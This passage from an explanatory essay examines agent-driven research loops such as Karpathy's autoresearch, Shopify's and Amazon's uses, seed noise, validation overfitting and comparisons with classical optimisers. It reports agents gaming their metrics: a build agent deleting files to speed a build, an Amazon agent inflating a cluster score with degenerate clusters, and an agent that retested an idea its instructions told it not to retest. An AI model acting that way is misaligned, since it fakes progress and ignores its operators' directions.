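For Run 5, Karpathy ran a private version of autoresearch for two days on a 12-layer model. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 improved the model, with gains that added up, according to Latent Space. Karpathy then applied those changes to the 24-layer model that the leaderboard uses, and training time fell by 11 per cent.

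This gain is unlikely to be luck. Karpathy had trained the Run 4 version seven times with identical settings, getting CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven runs missed the threshold. He trained the Run 5 version five times and got an average of 0.269, even though each run used fewer training tokens per parameter (8.7 instead of 9.5). Validation bits per byte also fell slightly, from 0.71854 to 0.71808. So the changes together worked on a model twice as deep as the one on which the agent had found them, and on tests that the loop had not used. The entry doesn't show how much each of the 20 changes contributed.

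The rules of nanochat's leaderboard also filter out some narrow gains, because a change is accepted only if it should work across models of different depths and does not bloat the code. A person makes that judgement, and autoresearch has no equivalent step.

Run 4, the entry just before the agent's, was a bigger improvement. It cut the time by 27 per cent, mainly by switching to the ClimbMix dataset, which another user had found to work well with nanochat. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. An agent that can edit only `train.py` could not have switched datasets.

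Apidog lists Run 6 at 1.65 hours with a CORE score of 0.2626. The two rounds of autoresearch together reduced training time by 18 per cent.

### What kinds of change did the agent keep?

Garry's List reproduces most of the labels from the front-page chart. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two oversights that the agent found in the existing code during the two-day run. The table combines these with changes from the second round.

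| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Corrected oversights | Added a missing multiplier in the attention mechanism; added regularisation to the value embeddings, which had none |
| Hyperparameters | Halved the batch from 524,000 to 262,000 tokens; raised two learning rates; lengthened the final phase in which the learning rate falls |
| Existing architecture options | Added a ninth layer; used short-range attention in four layers out of five instead of three out of four; shortened that range to 256 tokens |
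| New structure | Added "smear", which mixes in information from the previous token, and "backout", which subtracts part of a middle layer's output |
| None of these | Changed the random seed from 42 to 137 |

Most of the changes on the chart adjust something the script already contained. The number of layers and the attention pattern are part of the architecture, but they are also among the 14 settings that Ferreira and colleagues extracted for classical optimisers.

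The two oversights are more interesting. A person can read the code and see that the multiplier is missing, so the case for adding it does not depend on one score. The oversights also suggest that the starting script still had easy gains left, even though Karpathy had tuned it by hand for some time. An agent that starts from more thoroughly tested code may improve it less.

Smear and backout are new to nanochat, but both already existed elsewhere. The agent selected them, wrote versions that fitted nanochat and tested them. For the second round, Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists both mechanisms among the contest's recent improvements and estimates that backout saved about 2 seconds there and smear about 1.5.

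### Is it AutoML under a new name?

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy had only rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated choice of data, architecture and settings that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. Karpathy replied that the older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". He argued that autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet.

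Karpathy is right that the agent's search space differs from that of earlier neural architecture search, though "totally useless" is too harsh on a field that produced the EfficientNets. An optimiser working from a fixed list could not have read about backout in another project and written a version for nanochat. It could have found a missing multiplier only if someone had already put that multiplier on the list.

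The critics have a good case about what the agent did without specific instructions. Karpathy has said that it then falls back on something resembling hyperparameter tuning, and that he briefly considered naming the project "autotune". In his experience, the models tended not to pursue open-ended research directions. The agent produced the new mechanisms only after he had told it where to look. He also argues that an agent can tune ordinary settings more efficiently than a parallel sweep because it can approach the best value step by step. But Bayesian optimisation also learns from earlier trials, so his claim needs a comparison in which it and the agent tune the same settings on the same budget.

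### Faster software at Shopify

Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, was an early user. He first ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on internal company data, and reported a 19 per cent gain after 37 experiments. Kahn does not specify the measure or mention repeated runs, so the figure is hard to assess.

Lütke next targeted Liquid, the open-source template engine that he created in 2005 and that Shopify uses to build web pages. According to Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, Lütke wrote a prompt file and a script that ran Liquid's test suite and then reported the benchmark scores. Around 120 automated experiments produced 93 commits, most of them very small optimisations. Together, the commits made parsing and rendering a template 53 per cent faster and reduced the number of objects created in memory by 61 per cent. Lütke said the result was "probably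 somewhat overfit". The test suite can catch wrong output, but it cannot show whether the speed-up would be as large on templates outside the benchmark.

An engineer at Shopify similarly used an agent to make the build of Polaris, a library of interface components, 65 per cent faster. He first asked an agent to fix the problem in one go, but the result did not build. He then wrote a small extension that ran the agent in a loop and timed every version, starting from 19.1 seconds. The agent found that the build was preparing files that a later step compiled again from scratch, and converting all 580 component files when only 105 needed it.

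The agent also tried deleting many of the files, which made the build faster but was not acceptable. The engineer rejected such hacks by hand. The fixes he kept removed redundant work, and they are convincing for the same reason as the missing multiplier, which is that anyone can check them. Timing a build also takes less compute than training a model, so a doubtful gain is easy to measure again.

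### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, tried the method on Amazon's book recommendations, where experiments are much more expensive. They ran over 220 experiments on two systems in twelve weeks.

The first system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, arranged so that books that suit the same customer lie close together. Its score, Recall@6, is the share of cases where a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost hundreds of dollars. The second system sorts books into clusters within clusters, and its main score measures how similar the books in a cluster are. Its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on a single GPU and cost about 1/760 as much.

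Four engineer-weeks of manual work had brought Recall@6 to 3.79 per cent. The agents averaged 6.18 per cent over 11 evaluation dates, 1.63 times that baseline. They reached 6.90 per cent on the best date, 1.82 times the baseline, but the average is the fairer figure. In the second system, the cluster score rose from 0.348 to 0.735, compared with 0.26 for random assignment.

The first system's progress is relevant to the AutoML dispute. An agent that could change only settings and architecture options scored at most 3.73 per cent, just below the hand-tuned baseline, while one that could rewrite the whole training script reached 4.17 per cent. Chandran and colleagues then added a second agent, the Code Fixer, to repair each script before it ran, and the best score rose to 5.48 per cent. The score reached 6.90 per cent after they added a third agent, the Criticizer, which suggests a new direction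 when progress stalls. They argue that the added agents caused the gains, but each stage also built on the previous stage's discoveries, and they accept that they cannot fully rule out the effect of running more experiments.

Much of the computing time produced nothing. In the first system, 18 per cent of experiments failed for technical reasons such as running out of memory. One faulty script used a single GPU for over ten hours when it should have spread the work across several. In the second system, evaluator timeouts caused 11 experiments in a row to fail before a person stepped in. The Code Fixer, a response to such failures, corrected 14 faults the first time it ran.

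The agents also repeated their mistakes. The second system's instructions said that training for 100 epochs causes overfitting and told the agent not to test it again, but the agent tested it at least six times across several runs. At other times an agent made tiny adjustments to an exhausted idea, or spent ten experiments on one that was barely helping.

The hardest problem was the score. The agent found that it could raise the cluster score by creating many more clusters, until the deeper levels contained single books and were useless for browsing. It never checked whether the score was the right measure. The team added limits and further measures, including how well clusters matched genres and how many books they held. None of the more than 150 experiments met all three main criteria. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the goals conflict and dealt with the problem outside the model.

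In one case, however, an agent made an improvement that nobody had asked for. Only about 17 per cent of the books had any record of being bought with another book, and the hand-tuned system left out the rest. While testing an unrelated change, the agent noticed this gap and wrote a fallback that placed the remaining books using only their text, which increased coverage by a factor of 5.8. It could do this because its instructions included statistics about the data.

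Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight engineer-weeks. This is probably too high, because it includes time for failed and repeated experiments as well as useful ones.

The study reports no results from live traffic, though online pilots of both systems were under way. Both main scores come from stored data, and the study did not check them against what customers later did. *RecEvolve* (2026) describes a similar agent that worked on a mature production recommender, where some of the agent's candidates improved results in live traffic.

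## How chance produces apparent improvements

A loop that tests each change only once will keep some changes that do nothing, as autoresearch did when it kept a new random seed. Probability theory gives the expected number of these false improvements, and rerunning unchanged code shows roughly how large they are. Reusing the same validation data in every round adds a second kind of luck, which running more seeds does not remove.

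### How many useless changes a loop keeps

Suppose no edit has any effect, so scores differ only because of seed noise. The scores of the starting script and *n* edited versions are then *n* + 1 independent draws from one continuous distribution. The loop keeps a version if it beats every earlier score, and it never reruns the current best version.

After testing the *k*-th version, the loop has *k* + 1 scores, counting the starting script's. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the newest is the best with probability 1/(*k* + 1). The expected number of kept changes is the sum of these probabilities:

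$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{n+1}=H_{n+1}-1$$

where *H<sub>m</sub>* is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. The result is about 4.2 in 100 trials and 6.1 in 700. It does not depend on the amount of noise, so a less noisy test makes the false gains smaller but not fewer.

About two of the 4.2 false improvements come in the first ten trials. A progress chart of pure noise therefore shows quick improvement and then flattens out, much like the chart of a real search that has run out of easy gains.

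If the noise is normally distributed and a loop runs 100 trials that have no real effect, the best of the 101 scores, including the baseline, will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations beyond the true mean. The loop would report that difference as a gain. After 700 such trials, the average reported gain would be about 3.1 standard deviations.

Autoresearch's front-page chart shows 15 kept changes in 83 trials, where the model predicts 4.0, give or take about two. Luck could explain several of the 15 but is unlikely to explain them all. The New Guard describes another run, in which an agent ran autoresearch on a laptop GPU and made 8 lasting improvements in 127 experiments, where the model predicts 4.4. The count is less informative for this run than the size of the gains, because val_bpb fell by 0.041, about eight times the noise that the agent measured.

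Real loops differ from the model in several ways. Most changes do some harm, which lowers the number of false improvements. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposals improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. A large real gain raises the number of false improvements. Later versions build on the gain and score higher on average, so useless changes can again beat the old lucky record by chance.

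Scores may also be less independent than they are in the model. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained the same LLM twice with the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart, and got identical weights. Rerunning a champion with its old seed may therefore not measure noise at all. An edited version that keeps the champion's starting weights may also share some of its luck, which makes the comparison between the two less noisy.

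### Seed noise beside typical gains

Three sets of repeated runs let us compare noise with gains. The losses in the first row are in nats per token, so they are not on the same scale as val_bpb.

| Set-up | Seed noise | Gains from changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas: 163-million-parameter model, 3.4 hours on eight GPUs | Standard deviation about 0.019 (3 seeds) | 0.013 to 0.090 |
| The New Guard: autoresearch on a laptop GPU, 5 minutes | ±0.005 bpb (one seed test) | 0.003 bpb for the smallest kept change |
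| *Who Moved the Frontier?*: autoresearch on a Mac mini, 5 minutes | Standard deviation 0.038 bpb (26 runs) | About 0.11 and 0.34 bpb |

Thomas tested eight changes to a small GPT-2-style model, and six of them appeared to help. He then repeated the baseline with two new seeds. The original baseline had a loss of 3.692, worse than the 3.673 and 3.654 of the new runs. Measured against the average of all three, gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each training step) and more precise arithmetic no longer help. The gain from adding bias terms to the attention mechanism shrinks from 0.023 to 0.004. The three largest gains, which came from a new learning-rate schedule, the removal of dropout and a different weight decay, remain.

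He also measured two sources of noise separately. Losses spanned 0.011 when he varied only the randomness during training, and 0.017 when he varied only the starting weights. Gradient clipping does not alter the starting weights, so comparing it with the original baseline may be fairer than comparing it with the average. Even then, its gain of 0.014 is barely larger than the 0.011 that training randomness alone produced, and three runs are too few to establish whether clipping helped.

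The agent on the laptop spent about 60 experiments on changes that scored within ±0.005 of its baseline. It didn't recognize that these differences were within the noise until it ran one configuration with a different seed, and it still kept a change that improved the score by 0.003. Its two sessions, of 33 and 94 experiments, ended at 1.1001 and 1.0985, a difference also smaller than the noise.

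*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) tested every combination of three changes to the training script, with at least three seeds each. Halving the model's depth setting and halving the batch size each had an effect far larger than the noise. But the noise was about eight times what the laptop agent had found, and larger than the 0.028 gain from Karpathy's longer overnight session on a faster GPU. A noise figure from one machine or model size is therefore not a reliable estimate for another. These runs varied only the starting weights, so the full noise may be even larger.

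Error bars that cover only the choice of test examples leave out the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions. The paper treats runs that differ only in their seed as the control condition for any claimed effect.

### How many runs a real comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two versions, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the seed noise has standard deviation *σ*, each version needs about

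$$m=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. For a difference of one standard deviation, this means 16 runs of each version. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same calculation to reinforcement learning, where repeated runs had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per version, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99.

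A loop with 100 runs a night can run the current best version and five changes 16 times each, instead of trying 100 changes once each. Sixteen runs per version are enough to detect a gain of about one standard deviation. Detecting a gain of two standard deviations takes only four runs per version, so the loop can test 24 changes a night. Detecting a gain of half a standard deviation takes 63 runs per version, so comparing even one change with the current best takes more than a night.

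### Luck in the validation data

Repeating a run with different seeds shows whether a gain came from a lucky seed, but a change that merely suits the validation examples may score well with every seed. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with Thresholdout, a method that answers an analyst's questions without giving direct access to the held-out data. For each question, it compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The analyst can then ask many questions in sequence without gradually fitting the held-out examples.

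Blum and Hardt's *The ladder* (2015) applies a related idea to competition leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Competitors therefore learn little from tiny differences in score and cannot exploit them.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's answer to a single bit: whether the new model beat the best so far. The final model can then depend on the validation data only through a short list of yeses and noes. If *N* such lists are possible and there are *n* validation examples, the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy is at most

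$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

except with probability *δ*. With 50 submissions and 5,000 examples, the limit is about 2.4 percentage points for the first model. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible lists, but the limit rises only to 4.7 points because *N* enters through its logarithm. This form of the guarantee needs a score with fixed limits, such as accuracy, so it does not cover val_bpb directly.

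Overfitting in practice is often milder than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet following the original procedures. As Bertran and colleagues recount, accuracy dropped noticeably on the new sets, but models that had done better on the old sets largely did better on the new ones too. Years of tuning to the old tests were therefore not the main cause of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over 100 machine learning competitions on Kaggle and found little substantial overfitting.

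Bertran and colleagues found the same for agents. They ran research agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. Validation scores stayed close to hidden test scores throughout, and agents that received only the one-bit answer did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The researchers also had a second agent, without access to the validation data, rebuild the best models from prompts of at most 32 tokens, which leave little room for the quirks of particular examples. The rebuilt models came within 5 per cent of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

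The agents overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the hidden score. The second agent, working from prompts of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce any of the 38 inflated results, so rebuilding from a short description can catch severe overfitting. This method cannot confirm small gains, because its 5 per cent tolerance is larger than the 2.8 per cent improvement in Karpathy's longer session.

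The size of the validation set probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples per task, while Hu and Tang tested loops with as few as 16. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The gap also appeared when a newer model refined an instruction that already worked well. With 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

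### The validation gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench turns Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. An agent builds a model from the competition's training data and wins a medal if its final submission would have ranked high enough. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran four agents for 24 hours on each of 22 competitions. The agents used validation scores to guide their search. In the main baseline, these scores kept rising after test performance had levelled off.

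To measure how much the imperfect validation scores reduced performance, the researchers let some agents use the real test scores. Using test scores only to choose the final submission raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. For the agents using tree search and evolution, this worked as well as using test scores throughout the search, because they had already found better solutions that the validation scores had not identified. For the two agents that always built on the current best solution, it closed more than 60 per cent of the gap between using validation scores and using test scores throughout.

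These figures overstate what a better selection method could achieve, because picking the highest of many test scores favours lucky ones. A loop's best candidate looks too good for the same reason. Toledo and colleagues also tried a practical remedy. They took the three candidates with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test. This improved performance by about 10 per cent, but picking the best of three test scores also favours lucky ones.

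Toledo and colleagues called the gap overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, attributes it to noisy evaluation instead. The researchers first reproduced the earlier setup, in which agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The agents' average position was the 56.8th percentile of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. The researchers then fixed the data splits, hid the labels, scored every candidate outside the agent's control and used separate data to choose the final submission. With these changes, the agents' average position was the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72.

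Choosing the final submission on fresh data made little difference, though it should have helped a lot if the agents had been overfitting the data that guided the search. Test results also kept improving, which supports the noise explanation. But steadier splits don't account for all of the improvement, because the new arrangement also removed some faulty scores, such as the perfect validation scores that a bug had produced in one earlier run regardless of the data. At 24 hours, the agents still ranked about 4 percentile points below what they would have achieved by choosing the submission with the best test score.

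*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) found a similarly small remaining gap in the software that Toledo and colleagues had built. The ordinary agent reached a normalised score of 0.684. Agents that picked the best of 15 candidates at each step reached 0.748 when they picked by true validation score and 0.759 when they picked by test score. A reliable validation score therefore gave about 85 per cent of the gain from picking by test score.

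### What the remedies cost

The table compares four keep rules on a budget of 100 runs. It assumes that seed noise is normally distributed, that almost all changes are useless, and that earlier runs have established the champion's true average. "Real gain" means an improvement of one standard deviation.

| Keep rule | Changes tested | Useless change passes | Real gain passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, any improvement | 100 | 50% | 84% |
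| One run, margin of two standard deviations | 100 | 2.3% | 16% |
| One run with a margin of one standard deviation, then the same margin for the average of four new seeds | About 61 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Average of eight runs, 5% significance test | 12 | 2.5% | 81% |

Rerunning the champion gives an accurate measure of progress, but it doesn't keep out useless changes. A champion with a lucky stored score is hard to beat, so the search tends to reject both useless changes and small real improvements. Once repeated runs have brought the champion's score back to its true average, a useless change tested once has an even chance of beating it. The search therefore also needs to require that a change win by a margin or pass a second test.

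Once the noise is known, requiring a minimum margin adds no work to each trial, but it discards most small gains. *ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates this trade-off for an agent that updates itself after a few test tasks. A stricter rule cuts the chance of accepting a useless change from 17 to 1 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of accepting a helpful one from 65 to 25 per cent. A margin that is too small offers little protection. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study that included 693 runs of unchanged code and estimated that a one-seed check would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement, even with a minimum margin.

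Confirmation on new seeds uses extra runs only for changes whose first result looks promising. The third rule in the table finds about one and a half times as many real gains as the fourth on the same budget, because it tests about five times as many changes. It also accepts fewer useless changes. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* describes a loop that works this way. The loop first measures seed noise, then labels small differences as within noise and credits its best result only after repeating it on new seeds. It then resets each changed setting to its default, one at a time, to find out which ones mattered. A processor-design loop described below runs its layout software with several seeds for a similar reason.

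An apparent improvement must be retested on new random seeds, and the results from all of them must count. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company, one track of the nanoGPT speedrun requires results to clear a statistical noise floor so that nobody can win by trying seeds until one does well. In its own comparison of agents on the speedrun, Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most entries and continued the best one if it looked promising. This saves computing time, but even when three runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be 0.85 standard deviations better than the mean.

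Stricter rules for accepting changes do not always lead to a better final result. Hu and Tang compared several such rules with keeping any change that improved the score, and none did better over whole runs. Choosing changes on half of the questions and confirming them on the other half led to final scores 1.6 points lower on average, which is within the margin of error. A conventional significance test lowered final scores on one task by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another, because it rejected too many useful rewrites. These loops used the same questions in every round and had no training runs, so the result may not apply where scores vary with the random seed. Still, it suggests that a loose rule can be reasonable for searching, provided that someone else measures the outcome.

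A held-out test used only once provides that measurement with little compute, since it only has to score the starting and final versions. In the loops with 16 questions, scoring both versions on 64 unused questions took a tenth as much compute as the search. This removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error that large can still hide a real improvement, and detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. In a loop that trains language models, more held-out text is easy to add, but the final comparison also needs training runs with several new random seeds, because one lucky run can do well on any text.

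## Coding agents against classical optimisers on the same task

Karpathy argued that an agent can tune a training script more efficiently than older methods. In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested this on autoresearch, giving agents and classical optimisers the same script and budget. Classical optimisers clearly won when every method had to choose values for the same 14 settings. Agents did much better when they could rewrite the code, and one with a strong language model tied with the best classical method. A hybrid of the two approaches had the best average score.

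### Nine methods on one training script

Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, divided into five-minute runs, and repeated every search with three seeds. All searches started from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991. A run that needed more than 80 gigabytes of GPU memory crashed, and the optimiser received a score of 100 for it, far worse than any real result.

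Four of the methods are classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a large set of decision trees. Three others use a language model to choose values for the same 14 settings. Two of these are versions of LLAMBO, which replaces the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation with a language model. The third is an agent that reads past trials and suggests the next one. The eighth method is an agent that can rewrite the whole training script, and the ninth is the hybrid, Centaur.

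The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights. The researchers also ran the code-editing agent and Centaur with other models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Can change | Best val_bpb (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
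| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | Any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
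| Settings-only agent, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Random search achieved about a quarter of TPE's improvement over the default. The settings-only agent did worse than random search because it stayed close to its starting point. Its values for a typical setting varied by about 4 per cent of the allowed range, compared with 20 per cent for TPE.

The same language model did much better when it could edit the code, but classical methods found equally good configurations about four times faster. Editing code also requires a capable model. The code-editing agent scored 0.9910 with a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, no better than the default, and when it used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, about nine in ten of its scripts failed.

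### What the memory crashes show

Deeper models and larger batches use more memory, and whether a run exceeds the limit depends on several settings at once. The crash rate therefore indicates whether a method has learned which combinations are safe. TPE and CMA-ES learned this fairly well. LLAMBO crashed about as often as random search, which Ferreira and colleagues attribute to the smaller language models tracking past trials poorly. The Optuna version of LLAMBO's 61 per cent crash rate is weak evidence for that, because this version does not show failed trials to the language model. The original design does show them, and it still crashed in 48 per cent of runs.

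The crashes wasted little of the budget because each took less than 30 seconds. Random search started 568 runs per seed and completed about 250, while TPE completed about 280 out of 317. The same crash rates would waste much of the budget on a system where runs crash after several hours.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding crashes matters more than trying varied configurations, but two methods in their table are clear exceptions. The settings-only agent almost never crashed and had one of the worst scores, while SMAC crashed in over a third of its runs and scored close to TPE. A method has to avoid the configurations likely to crash and still explore the rest.

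### How Centaur combines the two

In every Centaur trial, CMA-ES first samples a candidate from a probability distribution that it updates during the search. Centaur tests that candidate unchanged in 70 per cent of trials.

In the other 30 per cent, chosen at random, the language model is shown the candidate first. Its prompt also includes the cloud's centre, size (the step size) and shape (the covariance matrix), the five best configurations so far and the last 20 results. The model can accept the candidate or replace it. It nearly always replaces it, and Qwen 27B did so every time.

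Centaur then trains a model with the chosen configuration, and CMA-ES uses the score to update its search distribution, whether CMA-ES or the language model proposed the configuration. Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES because a language model can easily interpret its state. The centre of the distribution is an ordinary configuration and the step size is a single number, whereas TPE's probability densities are hard to put into words.

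With Qwen 27B, Centaur scored 0.9763, against 0.9785 for CMA-ES alone. Much of the benefit came from avoiding bad searches. The three CMA-ES searches ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829, and the best of them nearly matched Centaur's average of 0.9739 with Opus 4.6.

It is less clear that the language model's knowledge produced the gain. In one search that the researchers examined closely, the model made 32 per cent of the proposals but only 25 per cent of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded less often than those of CMA-ES. The 0.8-billion-parameter model, which was useless at editing code, helped Centaur about as much as the 27-billion-parameter model did. A good control would replace the model's proposals with random changes to the best configuration.

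The share of trials proposed by the language model also affects Centaur's score. With the smallest model, Centaur scored 0.9744 when the model proposed 10 per cent of trials and 0.9849 when it proposed 80 per cent. With Qwen 27B, a share of 80 per cent gave 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone. Each of these figures comes from two seeds. The smallest model with a 10 per cent share came within 0.0005 of Opus 4.6 with a 30 per cent share, so it is uncertain whether a stronger model helps.

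### How firm is the ranking?

TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 were tied for practical purposes. TPE won by 0.0002, but each method's results varied by at least ten times that much between seeds. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, confirming a difference that small would take about 2,100 day-long searches with each method.

Even the agent's larger deficit, 0.0046 with Qwen 27B, is only 1.6 times its standard error, which is not convincing with three seeds. Centaur's lead over TPE with Opus 4.6 is promising at 2.2 times its standard error, but it also needs more seeds. TPE's leads over random search and the settings-only agent are secure, at about 6 and 12 standard errors.

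Ferreira and colleagues gave the classical methods one advantage that the code-editing agent lacked, a hand-set range for each of the 14 settings. One learning rate, for example, could vary from 0.005 to 0.2 around a default of 0.04. Even within these ranges, more than half of the random draws ran out of memory.

The 24 hours cover only training, not the time a language model takes to write its proposals, which favours the agents. But the code-editing agent was much more limited than the one in Karpathy's autoresearch. It received the best script and the history in a prompt and returned a complete new script. It had no tools and could not look anything up, so it could not borrow mechanisms from other projects as Karpathy's agent had done.

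### Later tests with newer models

Stronger language models have appeared since, and the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to rerunning the task with them. It compares Fugu-Ultra, a system that coordinates several language models, with three unnamed frontier models on autoresearch, using three seeds each. Fugu-Ultra had the best and most consistent results. The comparison included no classical optimiser, so it doesn't show whether an agent now beats TPE.

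Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, tested Centaur with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on other tasks. They compared it with Ax, Meta's software for Bayesian optimisation, and with their own agent, Sara. Sara can ask a Bayesian optimiser for suggestions or predictions, narrow the search ranges, and decide for itself what to test. The table gives the median gap to the best known result over ten seeds, so lower is better. Three tasks are tuning a neural network for a dataset, and one is finding the conditions for a simulated chemical reaction.

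| Task | Quasi-random search | Ax | Centaur, Opus 4.8 | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network for Airlines data | 2.29 | 1.30 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Network for Covertype data | 10.40 | 3.63 | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Network for Dionis data | 12.52 | 3.01 | 15.57 | 2.60 | 2.42 |
| Suzuki reaction | 64.16 | 1.31 | 20.47 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Centaur did far worse than Ax, and on two of the network tasks it did worse than quasi-random search, which spreads its trials evenly. Brunzema and colleagues suggest Centaur adapts too slowly because CMA-ES makes the first proposals alone. Centaur's success on autoresearch therefore does not carry over to every tuning problem, even with a better model.

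The agent Sara beat the optimiser Ax on all four tasks, but only Sara had a description of each problem. Without the description, Sara improved at about the same rate as Ax. Sara's advantage therefore comes mainly from information about roughly where good values lie, while the optimiser handles the fine search.

The researchers had also renamed the inputs of standard test functions and moved their best points. When they removed the Bayesian optimiser from Sara, the language model still recognised some of the functions from the scores and used what it knew about them. Prior knowledge may also affect new reruns of autoresearch, because logs of good settings have been public since March 2026 and newer models may have trained on them.

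Language models have more trouble when they know nothing about the problem. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 trials each on functions they could not identify. On two-dimensional functions with many good regions, the models beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 problems on average. On standard five-dimensional test problems, CMA-ES won 35 of 48 against the models, and Centaur won 38 of 48. The models kept proposing points close to the best one so far, which works only if a good region is nearby. Centaur's wins here do not contradict its poor results elsewhere, because Redko and colleagues compared it with plain language models, not with a strong Bayesian optimiser.

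The ranking also depends on the trial budget. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed only five trials on each of 30 machine-learning tasks. On its scale, 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches a published reference result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.31, while random search scored −0.03 and TPE −0.11. Five trials give TPE almost nothing to learn from. The benchmark also scored the last trial instead of the best one, which penalises any method that is still exploring. The result is good evidence that a language model makes better first guesses, but it is weak evidence about how the methods would compare over 300 trials.

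*Automating ML for Science* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the agent has a large budget and can change anything. Claude Opus 4.6 worked for 12 hours on eight GPUs to improve published scientific models. In a second condition, the same agent could only run random search or TPE over the existing settings, and it did worse on every benchmark. On Mars-Bench, the unrestricted agent replaced the main network and gained more than ten times as much as the restricted one. Half of the 20 starting models had already been tuned by their creators, so the restricted agent had less left to find. Autoresearch's default settings left more room for tuning, which may be why TPE did so well there.

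### AgentNAS: the agent builds the search space

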